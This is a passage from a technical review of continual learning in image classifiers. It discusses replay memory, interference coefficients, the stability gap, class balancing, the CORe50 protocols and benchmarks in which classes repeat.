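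Chance accounts for some of this spread. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class and Tiny-ImageNet only 50, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about five points on the first and seven on the second. The difference between the two extreme classes also tends to grow as more classes are compared. The difference between the halves is less sensitive to chance, and it was still large. The ranking of the classes was also predictable, which it wouldn't be if the differences were mostly noise.

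### Three sources of interference

To predict the ranking, Tamajo and colleagues compared the gradient of the loss on the stored images of a class $c$ with the gradient $g_c$ on all the class's original training images. Subtracting $g_c$ from the gradient on the stored images gives $b_c$, which would be zero if the stored images represented the class perfectly.

Gradient descent on $g_c$ alone would reduce the loss on the class. Any other component $v$ of the gradient harms the class if it points the opposite way, and the researchers measured this interference as

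$$I_c(v) = -\frac{v^\top g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

A positive value means harm and a negative one means help. They then defined three coefficients for each old class by adding up the interference over training:

$$\text{SIC}_c = \pi_c \sum_t I_c(b_c), \qquad \text{CIC}_c = \sum_{y\neq c} \pi_y \sum_t I_c(b_y), \qquad \text{NIC}_c = \pi_{\text{new}} \sum_t I_c(g_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of the batch from old class $c$, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the share from all the new classes together, and $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient on the new images. The self-induced coefficient (SIC) measures harm from the class's own unrepresentative stored images, the cross-class coefficient (CIC) measures harm from the unrepresentative images of other old classes, and the new-dataset coefficient (NIC) measures harm from the new classes.

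Suppose the wildlife camera's network assigns the fox class a probability of 0.99 on its stored fox photos, but only 0.60 on average on the original fox photos. The gradient on the fox logit is then −0.01 for the stored photos and −0.40 for the originals, so the mismatch is 0.39 and, for this logit alone, so is the interference. The stored photos hardly push the fox logit up, although the full set would push it up strongly. Drawing the stored photos more often would help little, since the network already classifies them almost perfectly.

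Computing gradients for the whole network at every update would take too long, so the researchers computed them only for the output layer, at the start of training and after each pass through the data. For NIC, they used only the weights that produce the old class's own logit. The next table shows how well each coefficient ranked the old classes by forgetting, where a rank correlation of 1 would be perfect. The ranges cover the averages for the second and third groups.

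| Predictor | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SIC (own stored images) | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| NIC (new classes) | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| CIC (other old classes' stored images) | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three in a linear model | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

The linear model's average error was between 0.06 and 0.10 on the forgetting scale for steps left out of the fitting. It did much better than the average-logit measure of Xu and colleagues. Values from roughly the first quarter of training predicted the ranking almost as well as values from all of training.

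### Do the coefficients explain the forgetting?

Tamajo and colleagues acknowledge that good predictions do not establish a cause. SIC may predict well partly because of how it is defined. In the fox example, the mismatch is large because the network already does badly on the original fox photos, and such a network will probably do badly on the test photos too. The early measurements weaken this objection somewhat, because they predict well despite being taken long before the final test.

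A controlled experiment tested whether interference from new classes raises an old class's SIC. The researchers took single training steps and reran each one 19 times with different new classes, keeping the memory, starting weights and random seed the same. Within each step, an old class tended to have a higher SIC in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more (average correlations of 0.40 to 0.76). New classes may therefore cause some forgetting indirectly, by moving the network to weights that suit the stored images of an old class but not its other images. The experiment did not change SIC directly, so whether a higher SIC causes forgetting remains untested.

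It would be hard to reduce the remaining forgetting by storing more images of the classes with high SIC, because calculating SIC requires the original images that the learner has discarded. SIC also depends on which classes arrive next, and the learner has to choose what to store before it knows that. Tamajo and colleagues suggest that evening out the interference from the new classes may be more practical, but they didn't test a method for doing so.

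### The drop after new data arrives

The experiments so far measured accuracy at the end of each group. Between those points, accuracy on old classes can fall much further and then recover. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, named this temporary drop the stability gap. If $a_0$ is the accuracy on old material just before the new data arrives and $a_n$ is the accuracy $n$ updates later, a common measure is

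$$\text{gap} = \frac{a_0 - \min_n a_n}{a_0}$$

*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy, so that a network with little accuracy to lose doesn't appear stable. Some studies report the drop in percentage points instead. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) measures the gap using the lowest accuracy within a thousand batches of the switch. Its learners that replayed old data throughout the stream had gaps of about 1.5 or 16 points, depending on their design. A learner that replayed old data only in a separate offline phase had a gap of 38 points, because nothing restored the old knowledge until that phase began.

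Infrequent tests can miss the lowest accuracy a network reaches during training. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with ordinary replay on Mini-ImageNet, split into 20 groups of classes, and recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier group after the network had learned it. This minimum averaged 0.5% across the groups when they tested after every update and 3.6% when they tested after every thousand updates. The final average accuracy was 32.9%, so most groups had at some point fallen almost to zero and then partly recovered.

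The gap also appears when the classes stay the same and only the image style changes, such as from clip art to paintings. Pusch and Sabatelli (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also found it outside classification, in systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward.

The gradient formula suggests why equal shares do not prevent the drop. Suppose a balanced batch contains nine stored photos and one lynx photo. The network gives the correct species a probability of 0.99 for each stored photo, but only 0.01 for the lynx photo. Each stored photo then pushes its correct logit up by 0.01, while the lynx photo pushes the lynx logit up by 0.99. The lynx photo is a tenth of the batch but supplies about 92% of the total push. The stored photos begin to push strongly only after the network has started to get them wrong. De Lange and colleagues similarly explain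 the gap by separating the part of the gradient that learns new material from the part that preserves the old.

### A drop without new classes or missing data

In 2024, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, tested whether the drop would occur in about the easiest setting. They trained a ResNet on half the images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then continued training on both halves together. Both halves came from the same distribution, and the learner kept all its old data. Every class was equally common overall, so random mini-batches were class-balanced in expectation.

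Test accuracy still fell from 89% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 38% on CIFAR-100, which gives normalised gaps of 0.17 and 0.42. The networks needed about 3,500 to 4,500 updates before their accuracy stayed above its earlier level. When the researchers withheld the first half of CIFAR-100 during the second stage, accuracy fell further, to 20%. The gap was also larger when the first stage used less of the data.

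The early updates did what they were supposed to do on their own mini-batches. Each one lowered the loss on the images it used, but accuracy on the test images fell. Yet the drop was avoidable in principle. The researchers drew a straight line between the weights at the start of the second stage and those at the end, and the loss stayed low all the way along it. Gradient descent took a different route through weights with a higher loss. (The line is no use as a training method, because drawing it requires the final weights.)

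Kamath and colleagues' result rules out several simple explanations for the gap, though they offer no new one. New classes, unequal class shares and missing old data can each make the drop worse, but none is necessary for it. One remaining difference is that the network had already trained on the first half of the images, typically for a hundred passes, and had never seen the second half.

### Class balancing makes the gap smaller

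Unequal shares aren't the only cause of the gap, but correcting them can reduce it. In *Reducing the stability gap for continual learning at the edge* (2025), Wei, Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues tested this for small devices with little memory. They used a stream of 391 groups of images from CORe50, a dataset of everyday objects. The first group had 3,000 images of ten classes, and each later group had 300 images of a single class, either new or already known.

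Their baseline was AR1\*, a replay method that stores the network's internal activations instead of the original images. They added either of two forms of balancing:

- Class weights multiplied the loss on each example by the inverse of its class's frequency in the memory and the new data together.
- Undersampling cut the new data down to the size of the smallest class in memory.

The table gives the lowest accuracy each class reached after it first appeared, averaged over the classes, and the final accuracy. Each figure is an average of five runs.

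| Memory size | Measure | No balancing | Undersampling | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Lowest | 3.2% | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| | Final | 64.7% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| 1,000 | Lowest | 5.0% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| | Final | 74.5% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 1,500 | Lowest | 6.2% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| | Final | 78.0% | 78.1% | 77.9% |

With 500 stored examples, balancing the batches raised final accuracy by nine to ten points. With 1,500, it made no clear difference to final accuracy but still raised the lowest accuracy by four to six points.

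Wei and colleagues conclude that balancing can reduce the stability gap or remove it completely. Their evidence for complete removal is a plot of accuracy on the first ten classes over a short part of the stream, with 500 stored examples. With undersampling, accuracy didn't drop when three new classes arrived, and with class weights it dropped only slightly, for the first of them. But over the whole stream, accuracy on the average class still fell to 12% or less at some point under every method. Some of these low points may have occurred soon after a class first appeared, before the network had learned it well, so they may not measure the stability gap alone.

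### A few examples leave the boundary undecided

Even after accuracy recovers from the temporary drop, the network's information about an old class comes mainly from its stored examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that a modest memory can keep the features of old classes separable, as their probes showed, but holds too little information to set the output layer's boundaries correctly. Many different boundaries can fit the stored examples with almost no error.

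For instance, suppose the network has one feature, and the two stored fox photos have values of 1.0 and 1.2, while the deer photos range from 2.6 to 4. Any boundary between 1.2 and 2.6 separates the training photos perfectly. But if foxes in general range from 0.5 to 2.4, a network with its boundary at 1.5 would still label many foxes as deer. Drawing the two stored photos more often adds no examples from the rest of the fox range, just as it adds no daytime photos when all the stored ones were taken at night.

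Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the mean and spread of the stored examples' features differed from those of the whole class, and that the difference persisted as they enlarged the memory. They link this to well-trained networks' tendency to pack the features of each class's training examples tightly together. When the memory is small, the stored examples become especially concentrated and are a poor guide to how much the class varies. They suggest preventing this concentration as a possible remedy.

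Tamajo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, which had already suggested that replay keeps a network within the low-loss region it first reached but lets it overfit the stored examples there.

Xu and colleagues measured how storing more images affects the accuracy of LUCIR, with and without their remedy. They started with 50 CIFAR-100 classes, added ten at a time, and averaged the accuracy over all the steps.

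| Stored images per class | LUCIR | LUCIR with CLAD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.7% | 58.2% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 63.3% | 65.5% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 66.2% | 67.6% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 67.6% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 68.6% | 69.1% | 0.5 |

Increasing the memory from five to ten images per class added 7.6 points, while increasing it from 30 to 40 added only one. The remedy for similar classes also helped most when the memory was smallest. But in this experiment, a larger memory both gave the network a better sample of each old class and reduced the ratio of images in a new class to images in an old one from 100 to 12.5.

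The CIFAR-100 results of Tamajo and colleagues avoid this problem, since stored images always filled half the batch. With the second group, every class had an equal share of the batch whether the memory held 40 or 200 images of it, yet forgetting was much more even with 200. The number of different images therefore matters separately from how often the learner draws them. The class-weighted learners of Wei and colleagues also improved with more memory, from 74.5% with 500 examples to 77.9% with 1,500, although the researchers used larger batches with the larger memories. A network trained on all the data at once reached 84.9%.

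### Can a learner forget with all its past data?

Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) prove in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* that forgetting can persist even when a learner keeps every past example, at least in a simple network. Their learner faces a series of yes-or-no tasks and, whenever a new one arrives, trains on all the data from every task so far. All tasks have the same number of examples and the two answers are equally likely, so the data is balanced.

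Each input has two parts. For an example of task $m$ with label $y$, which is +1 or −1, they are

$$x^{(1)} = \alpha_m\, y\, v_m, \qquad x^{(2)} = \xi$$

The first part is the signal. It points along a direction $v_m$ of length 1, and $\alpha_m$ sets its strength. The second part is random noise that has nothing to do with the label, with $d$ dimensions and a standard deviation of about $\sigma$ in each. The network has $R$ hidden units with weight vectors $w_r$, and it answers "yes" if its output is positive:

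$$F(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big[\big(w_r^\top x^{(1)}\big)^3 + \big(w_r^\top x^{(2)}\big)^3\Big]$$

The network can fit its training examples by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each one, but only the signal helps with new examples. Let $A_{p,k} = v_p^\top v_k$ be the overlap between the signals of tasks $p$ and $k$, which the model assumes is never negative. The signal available for task $k$ after $m$ tasks, relative to the noise, is

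$$S_k(m) = \frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3 A_{p,k}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

The denominator is the cube of the noise vector's typical length, and the cubes come from the network's cubic units. Only tasks that share task $k$'s signal add to the sum, but unrelated tasks still bring new noise for the network to memorise.

The theorem counts a task as forgotten if the network first classifies new examples of it almost perfectly and later does hardly better than guessing. Leaving out constant factors, this can happen to task $k$ if

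$$S_k(k) \gtrsim \frac{1 + nk^2/\sqrt{d}}{kn} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_k(m) \lesssim \frac{\alpha_k R^{1/3}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per task. The first condition makes the signal strong enough for the network to learn the task initially. The second keeps the accumulated signal too weak to protect it afterwards. (There is also a technical lower limit on $S_k(m)$.) The theorem gives a separate condition under which the network remembers the task. As stated, its range overlaps the range for forgetting, and the theorem promises only that there are training times at which the outcomes occur. The ratio is therefore not a sharp dividing line.

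In a simulation with three tasks, weak signals and almost no overlap between them, the network learned the first task and then forgot it despite full replay. More overlap prevented the forgetting. Ding and colleagues also tested a ResNet on CIFAR-100 photographs, with a separate output layer for each task. The network learned to tell bicycles from other things, then learned to do the same for either motorcycles or orchids. Full replay preserved its performance on bicycles in both cases, slightly better when the second task was motorcycles. The test supports the claim that related tasks help each other, but it did not produce the catastrophic forgetting that the theorem allows.

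The theorem does not apply directly to class-incremental networks. Ding and colleagues describe their setting as task-incremental, and each test has a single yes-or-no answer, so the model never divides probability between bicycles and motorcycles.

This difference can reverse the effect of similarity. In the theorem's setting, a wheel can be evidence for "yes" in both the bicycle task and the motorcycle task, so learning one reinforces the other. In class-incremental learning, the same wheel is evidence for two competing answers. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that old classes tend to be forgotten more when the new ones resemble them.

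The proof also assumes a small network with cubic units, noise that never overlaps with any signal, and far fewer examples than input dimensions. In that model, it shows that neither storing all the old data nor balancing the batches guarantees that a network will remember. It is unknown how often deep class-incremental networks meet similar conditions. Kamath and colleagues also kept all the old data, and their networks did eventually regain the lost accuracy.

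## How do tests with new examples differ from tests with new classes?

Tests that add new examples of known classes usually cause much less forgetting than tests that add new classes, because training keeps updating the output layer on the known classes. Class-balanced mini-batches therefore matter less in the first kind of test, while variety within each class may matter more. Accuracies from the two kinds of test are hard to compare directly, partly because researchers include different classes in the test set.

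### From new classes to new examples

Suppose a wildlife camera moves to a new forest every month and photographs the same ten species in each. Training a model on each month's photos in turn is instance-incremental learning, which here means learning from new examples of the same classes, not updating the model one example at a time. A second camera stays in one place and each month photographs only one species, which it has not photographed before.

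| | New examples | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classes in each stage of training | Usually all of them | Only the new ones |
| Classes in the test | All of them | Those seen so far, or all that will ever arrive |
| Accuracy from guessing among the known classes | Constant | Falls as classes arrive, if the test covers only those seen so far |
| Likely main cause of error | New conditions shift the features and the boundaries between classes | The output layer favours the latest classes |

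A class's logit keeps falling once the class stops appearing in the stream, and this happens to every earlier species from the second camera. If the first camera's species are equally common, each makes up 0.1 of the examples every month, and no logit drifts far. An ordinary random mini-batch then already gives every species the same expected share, so class balancing has almost nothing to correct.

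The first camera's network can still forget. If the latest forest is under snow, the loss covers only snowy photos, and training can worsen the predictions for summer photos without raising that loss. The learner could balance its mini-batches across recording conditions as it does across classes, by picking a condition at random and then one of its stored examples. This idea is an inference from the loss, not an established method. It would require a record of which condition each example came from, and more memory. Ten species in twelve forests make 120 combinations, so a memory of 100 photos cannot hold one of each, although it has room for ten photos of every species.

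New examples do not always come from every class, either. If the first camera photographs only foxes for a month, that month's examples include none of the other nine species, and the output layer becomes biased again.

### The same model can score 20% or 100%

A model that has learned 10 of 50 equally common classes and recognises them perfectly scores 100% on a test of the classes seen so far. It scores 10/50, or 20%, on a fixed test of all 50 classes, because it has never seen the other 40. Guessing among the ten known classes would score 10% on the first test and 2% on the second.

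The table continues the example for a stream that starts with ten classes and adds five per stage. One network forgets nothing, and the other recognises only the classes of the latest stage.

| Classes seen | Perfect memory, classes seen so far | Perfect memory, all 50 | Latest stage only, classes seen so far | Latest stage only, all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 15 | 100% | 30% | 33% | 10% |
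| 30 | 100% | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A network's score on the fixed test can rise while it forgets old classes. For example, a network that learns five new classes and completely forgets three old ones still gains four points.

Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) chose a fixed test for *CORe50*, their benchmark of household objects, over a test of the classes seen so far. A test of the classes seen so far gets harder at every stage, which makes it difficult to see what each stage contributed. The fixed test also works unchanged when the classes stay the same. They thought a third option, letting the model reject an image as unknown, was the most realistic. But accuracy would then depend on how readily the model rejects images, so each test would produce a curve instead of a single number.

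### CORe50's three protocols

CORe50 consists of short videos of 50 objects, such as cups and scissors, that a person turns in front of a camera. The objects fall into ten categories of five, and by default each object is its own class. Each object appears in eleven sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. Eight sessions are for training and three are for testing, so the test always shows the objects in unfamiliar conditions. Lomonaco and Maltoni divided the training sessions in three ways.

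| Protocol | Stages | First stage | Each later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | 8 | One session of all 50 objects | Another session of all 50 objects |
| New classes | 9 | All eight sessions of 10 objects | All eight sessions of 5 new objects |
| New instances and classes | 79 | One session of 10 objects | One session each of 5 objects, new or known |

The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained further at each stage, with no stored examples. In the new-instances protocol, they came fairly close to the performance of a network trained on all the data so far, provided that the learning rate was carefully tuned and each stage was stopped early. In the new-classes protocol, networks trained the same way completely forgot the earlier objects.

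Lomonaco and Maltoni therefore tried CWR ("copy weights with re-init"). It freezes the features and trains fresh output weights at each stage, then copies the weights of the current classes into a separate set that it uses for predictions. Training on new objects can't disturb the copied weights of old ones. If an object returns, CWR averages its new weights with its earlier ones. CWR did fairly well with new classes, but in the mixed protocol it reached only about half the accuracy of training on all the data so far. That protocol also has far more stages with much less data in each, so the mixture of new and known objects may not be the main difficulty.

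### NICv2: spreading out the new classes

Lomonaco, Maltoni and Pellegrini (2019) point out in *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* that almost all 50 objects in the mixed protocol appeared within the first 10 to 15 of its 79 stages. Most of the stream was therefore close to a new-instances test. Their replacement, NICv2, spreads the first appearances more evenly. It comes in versions with 79, 196 and 391 stages, whose later stages contain sessions of five, two and one objects, respectively.

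They compared several methods that store no examples. Plain continued training, elastic weight consolidation and LwF ("learning without forgetting", which uses distillation on the new data) all did reasonably well with 79 stages but much worse with 196, and they could not learn effectively with 391. Plain training had been nearly sufficient when every stage contained every object, so whether it works can depend on how researchers divide the same videos into stages.

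An updated version of CWR and a related method, AR1\*, which also keeps training the features, lost only a little accuracy as the stages got smaller. AR1\* finished at 55% to 65%, depending on the number of stages, against about 85% for a network that retrained on all the data so far. (The version with 391 stages is the stream from Wei and colleagues' balancing experiments, in which AR1\* also had a memory.)

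At first, even AR1\* learned little in the longest version, and its accuracy never rose above 17%. The main cause turned out to be batch normalisation, although Lomonaco and colleagues initially blamed the single-class mini-batches. After they replaced batch normalisation with a variant that relies more on long-run averages than on the current mini-batch, AR1\* could learn from one object at a time. A poor result on a class-ordered stream therefore does not always indicate bias in the output layer.

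Another of their experiments suggests that changes in the features matter more when the classes stay the same. Some layers of their network detect small spatial patterns, and others combine those patterns. In the new-instances protocol, freezing the pattern detectors gave the best accuracy of the four options, and training the detectors while freezing the combining layers gave the worst. In NICv2, freezing the detectors barely changed accuracy.

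### One example at a time, in four orders

CORe50's stages contain hundreds or thousands of images. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* instead fed a learner single frames in the four orders described earlier, using CORe50's ten categories as classes. At regular points in the stream, it divided the learner's accuracy by that of a network trained offline, and then averaged the ratios. If the learner's accuracy on test $i$ is $a_i$ and the offline network's is $o_i$, the score after $T$ tests is

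$$\Omega = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{a_1}{o_1} + \frac{a_2}{o_2} + \cdots + \frac{a_T}{o_T}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that the learner did as well as the offline network on average, and higher scores are possible.

Every class had its own store of the same size, and after each new frame the learner trained on everything in the stores. The methods differed in what they did when a store was full. A queue discards the oldest frame. The paper's own method, ExStream, merges the two most similar entries into their average, weighted by how many frames each represents, and puts the new frame in the freed slot. Online k-means merges each new frame into the most similar entry. The table gives the CORe50 scores. For methods with a size limit, these are averages over stores of 2 to 256 slots.

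| Memory | Shuffled | By class, shuffled within it | Video order | Video order within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.808 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.327 |
| Queue | 0.959 | 0.760 | 0.911 | 0.677 |
| Reservoir sampling | 0.857 | 0.809 | 0.891 | 0.799 |
| Online k-means | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| ExStream | 0.951 | 0.868 | 0.950 | 0.882 |
| Everything (full replay) | 0.984 | 1.001 | 1.033 | 1.011 |

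The queue was class-balanced in all four orders, yet its score fell from 0.959 to 0.677. Most of the loss came from grouping the frames by class. In a shuffled stream, new frames of every class keep entering the queue, so over time the network trains on the whole stream. When the stream is ordered by class, the stored frames of a class stop changing once the stream moves on to the next one. Keeping the frames in video order within each class lowered the score by another 0.083. At one frame per second, each class has about 40 clips of 15 frames, so a queue with 16 slots holds little more than the last clip. The network then sees one of the class's five objects against one background. Methods that summarise the whole class lost less or nothing, which supports balancing conditions as well as classes.

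Full replay matched or slightly beat the offline network in every order except the shuffled one, where it came close. It therefore avoided catastrophic forgetting, but it needed a lot of computation. If the learner trains once on every stored frame after each new one arrives, it will train on a frame about 18 million times over a stream of 6,000 frames.

The learner without a memory scored lowest in video order, even though the classes keep returning there. This is partly because the score divides the learner's accuracy by the offline network's, which does not make the two orders equally hard. Suppose a learner only ever recognises the current class. In a class-ordered stream, the offline network is also trained on one class at first, then two, and so on, so the ratios are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, with an average of 0.29. In video order, the offline network has soon been trained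 on all ten classes and scores about 80%, so the same learner's 10% gives a ratio of only about 0.12.

Single-example learning can fail because of too little training as well as the order of the examples. On 200 bird species with about 30 photos each, the learner without a memory scored 0.034 after one pass, even when the stream was shuffled, while full replay scored 0.951.

### Class-incremental methods in a single pass

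iCaRL, LUCIR and BiC normally loop over each group of new classes many times. Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019), in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how they cope with a single pass. They divided ImageNet into ten groups of 100 classes and gave each method enough memory for 10,000 images. In the single-pass version, the methods used mini-batches of 51, the same size as those of REMIND, the researchers' own method.

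REMIND freezes the early layers of the network after training them on the first group. It stores compressed internal activations instead of images, so about 960,000 examples fit in the space of 10,000 images. For each new example, it replays 50 random stored examples and updates only the last few layers. When the memory is full, it deletes a random example from the class with the most stored examples. The table gives the share of test images whose correct class was among the top five predictions, averaged over the stages.

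| Method | Many passes over each group | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.6% | 28.6% |
| LUCIR | 76.6% | 56.8% |
| BiC | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| REMIND | 80.6% | 78.7% |

BiC was the best method with many passes over the training data but lost half its accuracy with only one. The classes arrived in the same groups either way, so the loss came from how much and how the model was trained. Hayes and colleagues mostly kept each method's published settings, and tuning them might have narrowed the gap. The systems are now old, but the change in ranking suggests that a method that succeeds with one kind of training may not succeed with the other.

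The same study also used CORe50 in the four orders. iCaRL, LUCIR and BiC appear only in the two class-ordered tests, because they are designed for classes that never return and would need changes to handle the other two orders. REMIND's average accuracy was 91.0% on the shuffled stream and 55.4% on the class-ordered one. The gap comes mostly from the test rather than from forgetting, because the test covered all ten classes from the start while the classes arrived two at a time. Even a perfect learner would have scored 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, an average of 60%. Relative to the offline network, REMIND scored 0.985 on the shuffled stream and 0.978 on the class-ordered one.

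A learner without a memory reached a relative score of 0.851 in video order, compared with 0.162 in the ExStream experiments. For the higher score, Hayes and colleagues first trained the whole network on 1,200 frames of CORe50. This suggests that how much a network forgets on new examples depends a great deal on its starting point, but they also tested it less often and used different layers and learning rates, which could have contributed to the gap.

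### Scoring improvement as well as forgetting

When the classes stay the same, a network that never updates forgets nothing, but it doesn't improve either. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Boundary-aware Knowledge Consolidation Generates Better Instance-Incremental Learner*, built a benchmark that measures both. They trained a ResNet on half the training images of CIFAR-100. The other half arrived in ten groups of 2,500 images that each contained all the classes, and the learner had to improve without access to the earlier data. Let $P_t(D)$ be the accuracy on data $D$ after group $t$. The two scores are

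$$\text{improvement} = P_{10}(D_{\text{test}}) - P_0(D_{\text{test}}), \qquad \text{forgetting} = P_{10}(D_0) - P_0(D_0)$$

where $D_0$ is the original half of the training images. A negative forgetting score means that accuracy on those images fell. The next table gives both scores in percentage points, for CIFAR-100 and for 100 ImageNet classes divided in the same way. iCaRL and PODNet stored 20 images per class.

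| Method | CIFAR-100: improvement | CIFAR-100: forgetting | ImageNet: improvement | ImageNet: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data so far | +7.1 | −0.1 | +6.7 | +1.1 |
| Training on new data only | +0.2 | −9.0 | −2.8 | −15.4 |
| LwF | +2.8 | −8.0 | −1.8 | −16.1 |
| iCaRL | −4.6 | −33.1 | +0.1 | −11.6 |
| PODNet | −4.0 | −20.7 | −3.6 | −11.8 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | +4.9 | −1.9 | +2.3 | −5.8 |

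Training only on the new data barely improved the CIFAR-100 network and made the ImageNet network worse, even though every group contained every class and the researchers stopped each stage early. Nie and colleagues conclude that early stopping, which had worked on CORe50, is not always enough. In CORe50, each later session is as large as the first, but in these tests each new group was only a tenth the size of the original data.

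The forgetting score uses images that the network has already trained on, so it partly measures how well the network has memorised them. iCaRL lost 33 points on these images but fewer than five on the CIFAR-100 test images. Much of what it lost was therefore probably of little use for new photos.

The replay methods still performed poorly when they stored an equal number of images per class. Nie and colleagues suggest that the methods overfitted the few stored images. This fits the idea that class balance is not the main problem in tests with new examples. But it is a weak test of replay itself, because these methods were designed for new classes and the researchers changed them as little as possible.

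Their own method stores no images and trains on a mixture of the correct label and the old network's prediction. If the old network gives a fox photo a probability of 0.3 for "fox" and 0.6 for "jackal", the target becomes 0.65 for "fox" and 0.3 for "jackal". The network learns the correction while keeping some of what it had learned about how the classes relate. The method also trains on noisy copies of the images to preserve the old boundaries, and makes its predictions with a slowly updated average of the network's weights.

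New examples can still cause catastrophic forgetting if they differ enough from the old ones. Nie and colleagues also used Entity-30, a dataset of broad classes in which new subclasses arrive over time. For example, a network that has learned the class "dog" from pictures of poodles may have to learn that terriers are dogs too. Training only on the new data gave a final accuracy of 48.1% with four stages and 13.8% with fifteen, compared with 87.6% for training on all the data. Their method reached 75.7% with four stages and 70.3% with fifteen.

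### Do class-incremental tests exaggerate forgetting?

Most real streams fall between the two extremes, with new classes arriving while known ones sometimes return. In *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers rely too much on tests in which old classes never come back. A household robot or a self-driving car will encounter most things again, and each encounter helps the network retain what it has learned. Tests without this repetition overstate how much the network would forget in use.

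They think this has also distorted the choice of methods. Replay restores the repetition that the test removes, so its reputation as the best approach may partly result from the test. The focus on forgetting also distracts from other goals, such as using earlier knowledge to learn new classes faster, or learning with little computing power.

Cossu and colleagues ran no experiments but cite a 2019 study by Stojanov and colleagues, in which even a little repetition helped and larger amounts brought a learner's performance close to that of one trained on all the data at once. They do not want to abolish class-incremental tests, which are easy to build from existing datasets and have prompted much of the work on forgetting.

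Class-incremental tests are also worth keeping because repetition in a real stream is uneven, and rare classes benefit least from it. If lynxes appear in 1% of stages, there is about a 37% chance that at least 100 stages pass before the next one. For the lynx class, the stream is then close to a class-incremental test, even if foxes appear every day. Cossu and colleagues suggest that a pattern which never returns may not be worth remembering. This is sensible for an outdated product in a shop but not for a rare disease or a dangerous fault. Prequential accuracy, which scores each example as it arrives, would give such rare classes hardly any weight. Class-incremental tests are therefore useful as a stress test, but they poorly predict average performance on a stream with frequent repetition.

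### Streams in which classes return

Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) later varied the amount of repetition directly in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*. Their streams use every training image exactly once but differ in how many classes each stage contains. With ten classes and five stages, a stream with two classes per stage is an ordinary class-incremental test. With four per stage, each class appears in two stages, and with ten it appears in all five.

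Replay had a clear lead when classes never returned, and the lead shrank as repetition increased. This only partly supports Cossu and colleagues, because most other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. The exception was LwF, which soon closed the gap on Tiny-ImageNet and eventually overtook replay, without storing any images.

Repetition also changes how memory is best divided among classes. If foxes appear in most stages and lynxes in very few, the model keeps training on new foxes anyway, so storing equal numbers of both wastes slots on foxes. Hemati and colleagues therefore gave more slots to classes that had appeared less often. On streams with very uneven repetition, this greatly improved accuracy on rare classes without lowering it on common ones.

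Repetition has since become its own research topic. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024), a report on a 2023 competition, says that CORe50's mixed protocol included some repetition but provided no principled way to study it. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists class-incremental learning with repetition as a separate setting.

A more recent benchmark in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) shows how much the ranking of methods can change. All three tests started with 50 CIFAR-100 classes. In the test without repetition, the other 50 arrived in ten groups of five. In the two tests with repetition, 99 small stages followed, and any class, old or new, could appear in each stage. The chance of appearing was 15% for every class in one test and varied between classes around the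 same average in the other. The table gives accuracy on the classes seen so far, averaged over the stages.

| Method | No repetition | Equal repetition | Unequal repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.2% | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 45.9% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| PASS | 62.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| PRAKA | 63.1% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Horde | 62.9% | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| Weight aligning, 2,000 stored images | 42.7% | 50.4% | 49.2% |
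| Training on all data so far | 73.9% | 69.8% | 68.9% |

PASS and PRAKA combine distillation with replay from prototypes, which are stored summaries of each class. Both were among the best methods when classes did not repeat, but PASS did worse than plain training when classes repeated. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that small stages contain too few images to summarise a class well, and that distillation then passes on the errors. Their own method, Horde, adds small frozen networks over time and uses repeated classes to align the networks' features.

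The first two columns differ in more than repetition. The test with repetition also had ten times as many later stages, each of them smaller, and the learner started with only half the images of the first 50 classes. The researchers took the methods' settings from the test without repetition, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

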